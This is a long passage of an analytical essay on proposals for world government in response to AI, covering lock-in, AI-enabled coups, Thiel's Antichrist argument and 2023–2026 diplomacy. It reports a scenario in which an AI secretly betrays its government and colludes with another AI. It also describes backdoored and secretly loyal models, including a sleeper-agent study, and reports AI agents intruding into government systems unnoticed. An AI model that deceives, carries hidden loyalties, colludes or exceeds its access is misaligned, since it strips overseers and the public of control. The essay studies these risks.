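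MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that frozen voting weights stop matching the population as it changes. England had this problem until 1832, when Old Sarum, a hill where almost nobody lived, still sent two members to Parliament. Digital people make the problem worse. If they are conscious and have interests of their own, freezing the weights protects everyone else by denying digital people a voice, and MacAskill and Hadshar have no way to secure both that protection and a voice for digital people.

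They want the whole arrangement to be temporary, as Intelsat's was at first, partly so that it can be corrected later. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then people would have had time to think, and AI could help them. But amendments need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block any settlement it disliked. On the argument's own assumptions, the project could also have taken control of everything within those five years.

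Finally, countries outside the project would receive benefits and assurances to give them less reason to steal the weights, neglect safety or bomb the data centres. A country would qualify only if it trained no model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. In return, the country would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty.

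The profits could be valuable, because access to a technology is often not enough. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although the inventions of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both countries. The promise about sovereignty is worth less. If the project becomes as powerful as MacAskill and Hadshar fear, nobody could make it keep the promise, and if it is less powerful, other countries hardly need the promise. They would be safer with a safeguard they held in advance, such as their own kill switches, which MacAskill offers only to founding members.

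### The federation in "AI 2027"

A world government also appears in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast written as a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In one of the story's two endings, AI takes over. In the other, slower ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning, and a committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the system.

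In the *AI 2027* scenario, China considers going to war because it fears that America will gain an unbeatable lead. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an inspection agency, but adopt none of them. In July 2028 the leading Chinese AI, which secretly cares nothing for China, makes a deal with its American counterpart. The two systems publicly propose a peace treaty and design chips that can run only an AI built to enforce it, while the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages Beijing's efforts to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup and elections follow. Countries then join "a highly-federalized world government under United Nations branding but obvious US control".

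This is a federation mainly in form, because its members may run their own affairs but one country holds the decisive force. Wendt would call the result an empire. It is also unclear whether Americans as a whole are in charge. According to an appendix, the committee must eventually either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to subvert them, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues find both plausible. They stress that they are forecasting this ending, not recommending it, and that it relies on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

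The story supports MacAskill and Hadshar's worry about small boards more than their account of how one would come to rule. China stays close behind for most of the story, and the United States wins because the Chinese AI betrays its owners. If that AI had been loyal, the same treaty would have left two great powers, both with reason to keep it.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a plan it does recommend. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI gradually over perhaps a decade. The plan relies on several projects that can monitor each other, rather than the single project with a monopoly that MacAskill wants. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the group gives the plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees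 a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

### Could one project pull that far ahead?

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. A six-month lead is small at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times faster, the leader would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before its nearest rival reached the same speed. So the argument depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on what a project could do in those six months.

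In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the first of these. An intelligence explosion happens only if the feedback from better AI outweighs the increasing difficulty of making discoveries as researchers use up the easy ones. When the number of people and chips is constant, progress keeps accelerating only if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent. If the effect is smaller, growth slows down. Even AI that could do all the research might therefore not produce an explosion.

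Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI's contribution to AI research to become self-sustaining, each extra point on a common index of AI capabilities would have to make that research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents, the gain has been about 9 per cent. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though they find that it has been getting stronger. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they spend on running AI systems that do research. The estimate is decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but weak evidence about the next few years.

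Their model also raises doubts about concentration. They cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If experiments remain the bottleneck, the leader will need both clever algorithms and a steady supply of chips, which other companies and countries help to make. AI might also improve quickly at AI research but much less at everything else, including the work of a government or an army.

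A project that leads in AGI research must still turn that lead into power. An expert quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* in January 2026 cited "the enormous inertia in the real world". In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, policy researcher Andrea Castagna said that nobody can just drop a superintelligent computer into armies and governments that took decades to develop. This objection is strong if the project has to work through existing institutions, but weaker if it could hack its rivals' computers or sabotage their research, because neither would require anyone to adopt its technology.

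Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a slower and more peaceful route. If AI and robots can do all work, a bigger economy can build more workers and so grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose two blocs that do not trade start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output. By the time the first bloc's output reaches infinity under this formula, the second bloc's has only tripled. No real economy could follow the formula that far, but it shows how a modest lead might become an overwhelming one.

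The leader would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought expects this to be very difficult for the United States, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, and the new robots would then be in Germany. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would stop once AIs did the research, since no human employee would know anything worth stealing. That might protect the newest algorithms, but a buyer could still take a robot apart to copy it.

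Other governments would also have time to react if a bloc cut off trade or restricted its best technology, because they would see it happen. The countries left behind would include nuclear powers, which could threaten the bloc. A sudden lead inside one laboratory would be harder to see, and threats would be of little use once the leader could disarm whoever made them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends that any such project keep a special division to prepare for military threats, theft of the model weights and attempts by its own members to seize power.

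## Whether AI would make a world tyranny permanent, 2022–2026

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper uses *lock-in* to mean a situation in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Its argument gives a reason to doubt that people ruled by a single AGI project could outlast it the way Russians outlasted Stalin.

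Their claim is about what is feasible, not what is likely, and it covers good institutions as well as bad ones. Whether it holds for a tyranny depends on what has limited tyrannies until now. Rulers have struggled to control distant provinces, needed soldiers and officials who might disobey, and often not known what was going on. They have also died, and their successors have wanted different things.

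### Watching eight billion people

Kant expected laws to weaken as a government's territory grew, and for most of history slow messages were a large part of why they did. Spanish officials in the Americas, months from Madrid, answered royal orders they thought unworkable with the formula "I obey but do not comply." The telegraph and the aeroplane removed most of this delay long before AI.

Mass surveillance has depended on people to do the watching. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and some 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, roughly one for every sixty people. At the same rate, a world government would need nearly 140 million staff and informants, and it would have to monitor them too. AI could do most of this work, since it can already transcribe, translate and summarise far more conversation than any police force could listen to.

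Some evidence suggests that such tools work. "AI-tocracy" (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But the Chinese state already had a large and loyal police force to make the arrests, so the finding provides little evidence about whether cameras could control a hostile population on another continent.

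### Soldiers who refuse

Tyrants have always had to worry that their soldiers would disobey, though disobedience does not always stop them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His army went in without him, and the protests ended in a massacre. In August 1991 an elite unit in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

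Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways that a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country without much human help.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** This need not begin as a plot. A government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order.
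- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells the systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation passes the loyalty on, until systems that appear to serve the public are running the army's drones.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have far better AI than anyone else. They use it to hack the army's machines, to build weapons in secret, or to plan a more traditional seizure of power.

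A coup would not require a fully automated army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army out of the fight. Afterwards, strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped him take power.

All three routes require AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as cyberattack and strategy, and two also require armies or governments to hand important jobs over to it. Direct evidence for these scenarios is limited. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden purpose in a model can go undetected by some tests, but the researchers knew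 what they had planted. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a leading model would take a lot of technical work, and that colleagues would probably notice.

Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that language models obeyed blatant instructions to cheat more often than human helpers did. This suggests that a model will not necessarily refuse an order that a person would refuse, though cheating for small sums in an experiment is very different from firing on a crowd.

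### What the ruler does not know

People who fear a ruler tell him what he wants to hear. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. The state based its share on the false figure, and tens of millions starved over the next few years. A ruler with satellite images and software to read them could estimate the harvest without relying on officials' reports.

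In "The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control", the political scientist Eddie Yang tested AI censorship on Chinese data and found that it became less accurate where there had been more repression. Frightened people hide what they think, so the training data contain less of it. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem. Data from freer countries helped, but a world tyranny would have no such countries to take data from.

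A ruler could also make his own AI advisers less reliable. Developers train language models partly on people's approval, which tends to make the models flatter their users, and a dictator who marked down unwelcome answers would get more flattery. A ruler's ignorance therefore seems to be the limit on tyranny that AI is least certain to remove. But ignorance has seldom been enough to bring a tyrant down; Mao, for example, remained in power after the famine.

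### A successor who never changes his mind

80,000 Hours says totalitarian regimes have ended through war, resistance and the death of dictators. A dictator's death matters because each new leader is another chance of reform. If every new leader had a 10 per cent chance of being a reformer, a regime would have a 65 per cent chance of getting one within ten successions. There would be fewer successions if dictators lived longer, and none if an AI were put in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks with instructions to carry on the founder's policies.

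Even without a change of leader, purposes drift. The Catholic Church has kept the same scriptures for many centuries, and its teaching on lending at interest and on religious freedom has still changed a great deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could prevent such drift. In outline, their mechanism works like this:

1. The founders record their aims in much more detail than a constitution allows. They might store an AI system that understands what they meant, or possibly a digital copy of a human mind.
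2. The institution keeps many copies in different places, compares them regularly and repairs any that differ.
3. When a question arises that the founders did not foresee, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original, explains the situation and asks what to do. The copy has not lived through the intervening centuries, so experience has not changed its values.
4. AI systems carry out the answer, and they are powerful enough to stop any rival from destroying the institution.

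The second step is ordinary engineering. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error at a given point. A single copy would go wrong there about once a century on average. If nine copies were compared every year and corrected by majority vote, an error would survive only if at least five went wrong at the same point in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years. This assumes that errors are independent. A flaw in the software that compares the copies, or a saboteur with access to it, could affect all nine at once.

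The third step is less secure, because preserving a mind does not keep it competent. A copy made in 2040 and woken in 3040 would need someone to explain the past thousand years, and whoever explained them could influence its answer. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that large software systems grow harder to adapt as they age, and that digital minds probably would too. An institution that could not adapt might still last a long time if it had already eliminated everyone who could compete with it.

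The mechanism also depends on aligning the AI. If its makers get this wrong, the founder will not get the future he wanted, but no one else would be freed, because the AI could preserve its own goals by the same method. None of this has been tried, and no experiment could test a claim about millions of years, so the case rests on how plausible each engineering step is.

### How it might still fail

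A dictator who replaced his soldiers with machines would depend on the machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not following OpenAI's orders, so a ruler with similar systems would have reason to worry. Forethought notes that the AI systems that carried out a coup might later take power for themselves. The plotter may not notice this danger in time to be deterred.

Robots of the same model also share the same security flaws, so a single flaw might let an attacker, whether a liberator or another tyrant, take control of all of them. A human army has thousands of officers who might disobey, but no single trick turns them all at once.

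Before anyone's control was complete, generals, company heads and foreign governments would also each want AI that answered to them, and each would have reason to expose AI that was secretly loyal to someone else. The danger is greatest if a single project gets far ahead, because auditors with weaker AI may not find what a stronger system has hidden. 80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who tried to make his rule permanent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if it were technically possible, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It calls its numbers very uncertain, and a ruler who already controlled a world government would face no resistance from other countries.

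AI could also help citizens by making it easier for a regime's opponents to share information or spot official lies. Whether it does depends more on who has access to AI than on the technology itself. Different groups can check one another if everyone has similar systems, but a government that owns the data centres can read dissidents' questions and decide which ones to answer.

The most promising protection is to build some of the old disobedience into the machines. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that several independent groups test them for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy from more than one supplier. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But present military systems leave legal judgements to their human operators. To stop a coup, a robot would have to refuse orders that its commander insisted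 were lawful, and few armies will want to buy such a robot. Written prohibitions alone may not be reliable either. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, explicit instructions not to cheat reduced the models' cheating but mostly did not stop it.

These protections also have to be in place before a leader has an obedient AI workforce, because the leader can then order it to remove them. The timing would matter more under a world government, since there would be no foreign power to undo a mistake.

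### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The best-known version of the fear of a permanent world tyranny is religious. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist is a ruler who unites humanity before the end of the world. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four closed lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and repeated them in Rome in March 2026. He has also written two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for First Things, an American religious journal.

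The political argument comes mainly from the lectures. As Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* and WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* describe them, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear war, environmental disaster and runaway AI are real dangers.
2. People who are frightened enough of them will accept a ruler who promises safety.
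3. To keep that promise, the ruler needs power over the whole world.
4. Such a government would suppress freedom and bring technological progress to a halt.
5. The people who promise protection from these dangers are therefore a greater threat than the technologies.

In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things in July 2026, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but said so clearly only after he resigned. They quote a 2015 letter in which he wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They also trace his interest in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who wins the world over with a best-selling book on universal peace and prosperity. Solovyov's Antichrist says that Christ brought the sword but he will bring peace.

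Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict saw a likeness in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic as a basis for peace. They write of a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people "understand and fear", and do not discuss AI rules or treaties. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reads the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator, but that picture comes more from the lectures.

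The second step of the argument doesn't need theology, since Caplan and Bostrom made much the same point without it. The third step holds only for dangers that a few governments couldn't handle together. The conclusion requires some estimate of how likely each disaster is, and Thiel gives none, at least in these accounts.

The argument is also awkward for an investor in AI. If surveillance software and obedient machines could make a world tyranny last, someone who fears that tyranny has a strong reason to want limits on them. Thiel might reply that stagnation is itself a disaster and that AI is the best hope of avoiding it, but that would be a reason to accept the risk even if it is large.

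### What the popes have asked for

Thiel cites Benedict for support, but Benedict wanted a world authority. In the encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), a formal letter on Catholic teaching, he called for reform of the United Nations and for a "true world political authority" with effective power to protect security, justice and rights. Thiel and Wolfe do not mention this.

Benedict was repeating an older position. John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that the good of all humanity now raised problems too large for any state, and that the moral order therefore required a public authority able to act worldwide. Countries had to create it by agreement, because one that powerful countries imposed by force would serve their own interests. It also should not take over the work of national governments, a condition that comes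 from *subsidiarity*, the Catholic principle that a higher authority should do only what lower ones cannot.

Benedict also warned that the governance of globalisation must follow subsidiarity to avoid producing "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". He may have both feared the Antichrist and wanted a world authority, since he thought the authority's form would decide whether it was tyrannical. Neither pope explained what would keep the authority within its limits once it had effective power, which is the question Thiel's argument raises.

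Leo XIV, who became pope in 2025, has concentrated on AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared on 25 May 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he wants to "disarm AI" by freeing it from military and economic competition, placing companies under stricter national and international rules, and giving communities a say in how the technology develops. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that he compared the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a human achievement that concentrates power. Leo shares Thiel's fear of concentrated power but sees it in the companies and the race between them, rather than, as Thiel does, in the people who would restrain both.

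### The replies to Thiel

Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. Thiel's company Palantir sells surveillance tools to governments, and he was an early investor in many AI companies. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) adds that his lectures coincided with investors' worries about an AI bubble. Thiel's interests are a good reason to check his argument, but they do not make it false, and Caplan reached a similar conclusion without sharing those business interests.

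Lichtenberg's better objection is that this language ends the discussion. Thiel has called climate activists and AI safety researchers, including Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". If supporting any rule means helping the enemy, nobody can argue about whether a particular rule is well designed. Yuin Labs' *Termites* reports a similar complaint from the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, that Thiel turns every attempt to regulate AI or set up a global body into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist".

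Theologians disagree about Thiel's reading of Pope Benedict XVI. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Benedict believed the end was near, while Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands him.

A more serious dispute is about what should hold the Antichrist back. The New Testament mentions a restraining force, the *katechon*, which some political thinkers have identified with an empire. Wolfgang Palaver, the Austrian theologian who introduced Thiel to this tradition, rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to protect them from a world government. His *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) traces the katechon to archaic religion rather than Christianity. An empire strong enough to prevent a world state might also become one. Chua-Eoan's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist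 Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (2026) finds the same paradox in Thiel, who fears a global empire but wants a technological system to restrain evil.

Thiel once seemed to welcome something of the kind. His essay *The Straussian Moment* (2007) opens with Tennyson's lines about "the Federation of the world". In a passage that Hammond (2021) quotes, the essay dismisses the debates of the United Nations and recommends Echelon, a secret system of cooperation between intelligence services, as "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana". He may have changed his mind since, but a worldwide order run by intelligence services would have fewer checks on it than most of the treaties he now warns against.

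A treaty between states does not create a world state if its members can leave and keep their own armies. Thiel's warning applies more strongly to the draft by Scher and colleagues, because countries could not escape it by refusing to sign.

Whether the treaty bans the technology or develops it matters as much as who can leave. A ban on building more powerful AI would also keep it from a future tyrant, so even if the inspectors' powers grew into a government, that government would still need human soldiers and heirs. A consortium like MAGIC would keep building such AI itself, so the body enforcing the ban would also have the means of permanent rule.

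## What governments have accepted and refused, 2023 to December 2026

By late 2026 governments had accepted expert panels, annual meetings, declarations and a warning channel between Washington and Beijing, none of which can overrule a state. They had not agreed to ban the most powerful AI or to build it together. Nearly all of what they accepted is at the loosest end of the scale from global governance to a world state. The exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which binds all 27 member states, including any that object, and covers foreign companies that sell AI in Europe. It exempts military uses and national security.

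### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

Diplomats at the United Nations were discussing AI long before chatbots became popular. In 2013 a UN human rights expert warned about weapons that choose their own targets. The next year the discussion moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially inhumane weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a ban. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation described this history and a recent setback to the talks to the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg. In 2026 there was still no treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

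Governments agreed more easily on AI in general, because they promised less. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a risk of catastrophic harm but set no limits on anyone.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had just appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Their report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries took part in none of seven leading international initiatives on AI, while seven rich countries took part in all of them. The experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. They did not yet recommend an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but said states might need one if the risks grew more serious. Cihon and colleagues had given similar advice in 2020.

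Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Dwan, who was on the team that negotiated it, recalled that some developing countries distrusted talk of AI safety and wondered whether it was a way to keep the technology from them. Some feared another Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their bombs and forbids everyone else to get them. The suspicion was reasonable, since a limit on new AI projects would suit the countries that already had the best ones. By 2026 Dwan saw more agreement that governments needed to talk about safety.

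The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025 without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise the research once a year. They may not tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their mandate. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation said the UN was overreaching. The defeat had no practical effect on the United States, because any government can ignore the panel's reports.

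The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the UN as a leading force in governing AI. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had itself proposed an international panel. At the meeting, the scientific panel released a preliminary report on human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Guterres announced a global fund for AI, a network to build skills, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency. These may help poorer countries a good deal, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. They also had no power to investigate when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of the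 meeting.

The Security Council could in principle order Brazil or Japan to stop an AI project that it judged a threat to peace. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, and either country could veto such an order.

### China's alternative

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to share technology, coordinate rules and help poorer countries catch up. The proposal did not give the organization power to compel states that disagreed.

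*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, says that many developing countries find China's offer attractive. China treats access to AI as a right to development, which is what many of these countries wanted to discuss at the UN from the start. Chinese companies also release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use them. An agreement that covered only Western developers would not apply to these models.

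China regulates AI strictly at home, requiring companies to register their algorithms and label synthetic content. It also wants the UN at the centre of international AI governance. This would constrain China little, because it has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. Its support for the UN does not mean that it would accept inspectors in its own data centres.

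### September 2026

Several accidents that summer gave governments a reason to act. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the commission that regulates American capital markets. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. In June another OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The company learned of this in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on 10 September, though no treaty required it to report the breach.

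On 23 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the Security Council. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Altman warned that humanity could lose control of its future. In the same chamber, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. He had taken the same position there a year earlier, when he argued that decisions about AI belong to sovereign nations, not international bureaucracies.

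A few days later, Trump gave a second reason, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China by at least a year, and perhaps by two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that the country would not be "putting on brakes". The lead explains why he would refuse to share technology, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a pause. A country that is ahead by a year or more could slow down for several months and still be ahead. Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months, which would make even a short pause by the United States alone risky. On either figure, the United States would lose less of its lead in a pause that China joined than in one it took alone.

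Twenty countries and the European Union called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with the help of a global oversight body. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or India. The call is not binding, but it matters because the signatories, some of them close American allies, asked for something the United States had just rejected.

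On 29 September Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". It encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee is the company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "consequences" for companies that broke the accord but did not say what they would be.

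The lack of an authority above states cannot fully explain this choice, because the American government has authority over American companies and could have passed a law. Fear of losing the race with China explains part of it, but some of the measures, such as sending the auditors' reports to a public agency, would hardly have slowed anyone down.

Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents. It could bind only companies that joined, and OpenAI's handling of the Australian case counts against letting them write the reporting rules.

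### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI talks within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led them. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington later that month and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments described the results differently.

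| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Warnings (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Safety (November) | "Minimum guardrails", which the presidents did not define | Closer communication on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
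| Armed forces (November) | No major military operation without human involvement | No separate rule for armed forces |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the September wording from both governments' statements. The difference over names matters little. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

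A channel for reporting AI incidents could keep the United States and China from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not deliberate. But in mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not defined an incident, and Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

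Even through a well-designed channel, a government can share only what it knows. OpenAI missed its own agents' visits to American government websites, so the American government could not have warned anyone about similar visits to Chinese ones. The channel would be much more useful if each country required its companies to report incidents to it quickly, and neither country needs the other's agreement to do this.

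The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It did not limit any weapons, but that August the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty was easy to check because countries could detect such explosions from far away. Nobody can yet check an AI agreement so easily, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, in which case news of Chinese progress could end them.

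Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

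Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they "didn't get into the definition". He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The rule on military AI comes from Bessent's account on CNBC the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that AI must remain under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to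 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Bessent's version covers many more weapons than the 2024 agreement, but it leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the rule. Monitoring would be hard even if both governments wanted it, because from outside, a system that attacks by itself looks much like one whose operator approves every suggestion in half a second. The rule also puts no limit on building more powerful AI, which is probably one reason both presidents could accept it.

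None of these agreements can bind either country against its will. The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations, so they may also suffer if those go badly, and the current tariff truce expires in January 2027. The two sides set the next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They also planned a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi for mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

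### The middle powers

By the end of October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. To create the agency, states would have to negotiate a treaty, which would bind only those that ratified it. If neither the United States nor China joined, the agency would have few leading developers to inspect.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that the middle powers use their markets instead. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members would jointly admit only AI that has passed safety tests and independent audits. This could put pressure on companies without American or Chinese approval, since few would want to lose so many customers.

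It would work less well on AI that never reaches the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an exercise inside OpenAI, so a test before release would have come too late. The middle powers would have to make market access depend on how a company runs its laboratory, and the American government would probably object to foreign auditors there. Open-weight models are another problem, because once a company publishes one, people can copy it without the company's help.

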